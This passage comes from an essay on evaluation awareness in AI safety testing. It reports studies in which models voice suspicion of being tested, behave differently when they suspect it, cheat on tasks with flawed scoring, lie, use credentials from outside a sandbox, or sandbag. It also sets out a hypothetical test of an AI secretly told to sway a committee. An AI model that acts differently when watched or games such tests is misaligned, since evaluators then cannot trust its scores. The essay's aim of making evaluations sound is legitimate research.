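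Counting how often models mention a test unprompted has the opposite weakness, because a model may detect a test without mentioning it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that six OpenAI models voiced suspicion of being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of cases in tests of whether they heeded warnings, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in similar real use. Newer models seem to suspect tests more often. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model.

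### What suspicion does to the result

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared the six OpenAI models' test results with their behaviour in similar situations during real programming work. Every model heeded warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae, although one might expect models that suspect they are being tested to behave better.

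The purpose the models attributed to the test seems to explain much of this. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Saying only that it was a test made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose raised success substantially and naming the wrong one lowered it. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison with real use, because the test situations only roughly matched the real ones.

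*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on one task that tempted models to cheat. Adding a sentence that said the task was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour" reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 per cent to 7, but the older Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57 to 53. The author calls the work very tentative. The result may still agree with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added sentence revealed both that the task was a test and roughly what it measured.

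Other research found smaller effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested, and another that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. This was reasonable if the evaluator couldn't tell how much the recognition mattered.

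Anthropic's reviewers have used tools for reading a model's internal activity to look for this effect, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test had shaped what the model did. In 43 per cent of the audit records for Mythos 5.2, awareness seemed to have shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or even in which direction. The complaint is fair, because evaluators who know only how often awareness affects a model's choices can't correct the test results for it.

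Anthropic tested whether models would leave a restricted computer environment. In more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the environment 39 per cent of the time and Mythos 5.2 only 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security. Mythos 5.2 may well be better behaved, but it may also be better at recognising when it is being tested, and those two figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

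An AI's awareness that it is being tested affects the committee result differently depending on what the tester wants to measure. Sandbagging can only lower the AI's score on a test of what it can do. An AI that succeeds in 60 per cent of runs can do at least that well in those conditions, whatever it suspects, but one that succeeds in 20 per cent may be holding back. If the tester wants to measure what the AI tends to do without instructions, the result could be too high or too low.

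*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three remedies: making tests more like real use, limiting what models learn about tests during training, and suppressing their awareness of being tested. The committee test is realistic in that four of the committee's members are real people. Realism is harder for OpenAI when it replays tasks from real use, because a second model has to simulate the software's responses, and inconsistencies can reveal the simulation. However, the committee's AI is secretly ordered to promote a randomly chosen grant application, which is a fairly strong sign of an experiment.

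Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested can work, at least in a model built for the purpose. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes researchers who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Outside testers often lack the access this requires, but they could still follow Hsu and Arnesen and vary what the AI believes about the test's purpose. If the AI succeeds in 60 per cent of runs when told the test measures skill at teamwork and 30 per cent when told it measures dangerous influence, the testers should report both figures.

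A model's ability to recognise tests may distort comparisons between models less than it distorts their individual scores. OpenAI says that models with better scores on its test of heeding warnings also tended to do better in real use, even though their test scores were too low. Similarly, an AI that scored 60 per cent in the committee might be more influential than one that scored 40, even if both figures were wrong.

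### When the score becomes a target

Suppose a government decides that no AI system may advise public bodies if it scores above 30 per cent on the committee test. Developers would then have a reason to train their systems on five-member committees with ten grant applications. A system might learn to leave people's decisions alone, as the government wants, or it might learn to be unpersuasive whenever it recognises the test's setting. A certificate like the one proposed for the Shepherd Test would create the same incentive.

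Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of the tasks that peralice and colleagues had designed to tempt models into cheating. Its average cheating rate was about 10 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws, and it seemed to lie and exaggerate about as much as Opus 5.5. This shows that a model can score very well on tasks built as traps and still be about as dishonest elsewhere as a model that scored worse, though it doesn't show that Anthropic trained Fable 5.2 to do well on such tests.

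Testers could write new versions of the committee test, as exam boards write new questions each year. They would publish one version and keep another private, in which, say, seven members choose a new head teacher. If a system's score fell from 60 to 25 per cent on the public version but only from 60 to 55 on the private one, its developer would mainly have changed how it does on the public test, not how it behaves in general. But outsiders can't check a secret test. Testers could publish each private version after use, but would then have to write a new one every time. They may have to do that anyway, because OpenAI finds that a setting that passes as realistic with one generation of models may not with the next.

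### What a test would have to state

Most of these difficulties are worse for the claim that the AI "can dominate" than for a modest description of what happened. A tester could defend the description by stating whom the AI influenced, in what matters, with what resources, for how long, and compared with whom. The table shows how far the committee test would be from supporting a claim about a whole town.

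| What to state | Committee test | Claim about a town |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over whom | Four volunteers who had not met the AI before | The residents, including any who organise against the AI |
| In what matters | One grant, from a fixed list of ten applications | Jobs, taxes and policing, and which issues come up at all |
| With what resources | One vote and typed messages, against people with no special defences | The offices, money and access the AI would really have, against the town's courts, press and elections |
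| For how long | One meeting | Years, including the time after people find out |
| Compared with whom | Ordinary people, negotiators and a 10 per cent rate with nobody pushing | People in the same offices, and similar towns without the AI |

A careful tester might therefore report that in one online meeting, with a single vote and no money, the AI got four volunteers to choose a randomly drawn application in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 45 per cent for negotiators and 10 per cent by chance. The tester would also report what the AI had been told about the purpose of the meeting and whether telling it something different changed its score.

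If the AI's influence disappears by the next meeting, the tester has measured persuasion, not social control. If it lasts for a year but the group's members could dismiss the AI at any time, it is social control without domination. To claim domination, the tester would have to show that the members couldn't dismiss the AI, or couldn't do so without serious harm to themselves.
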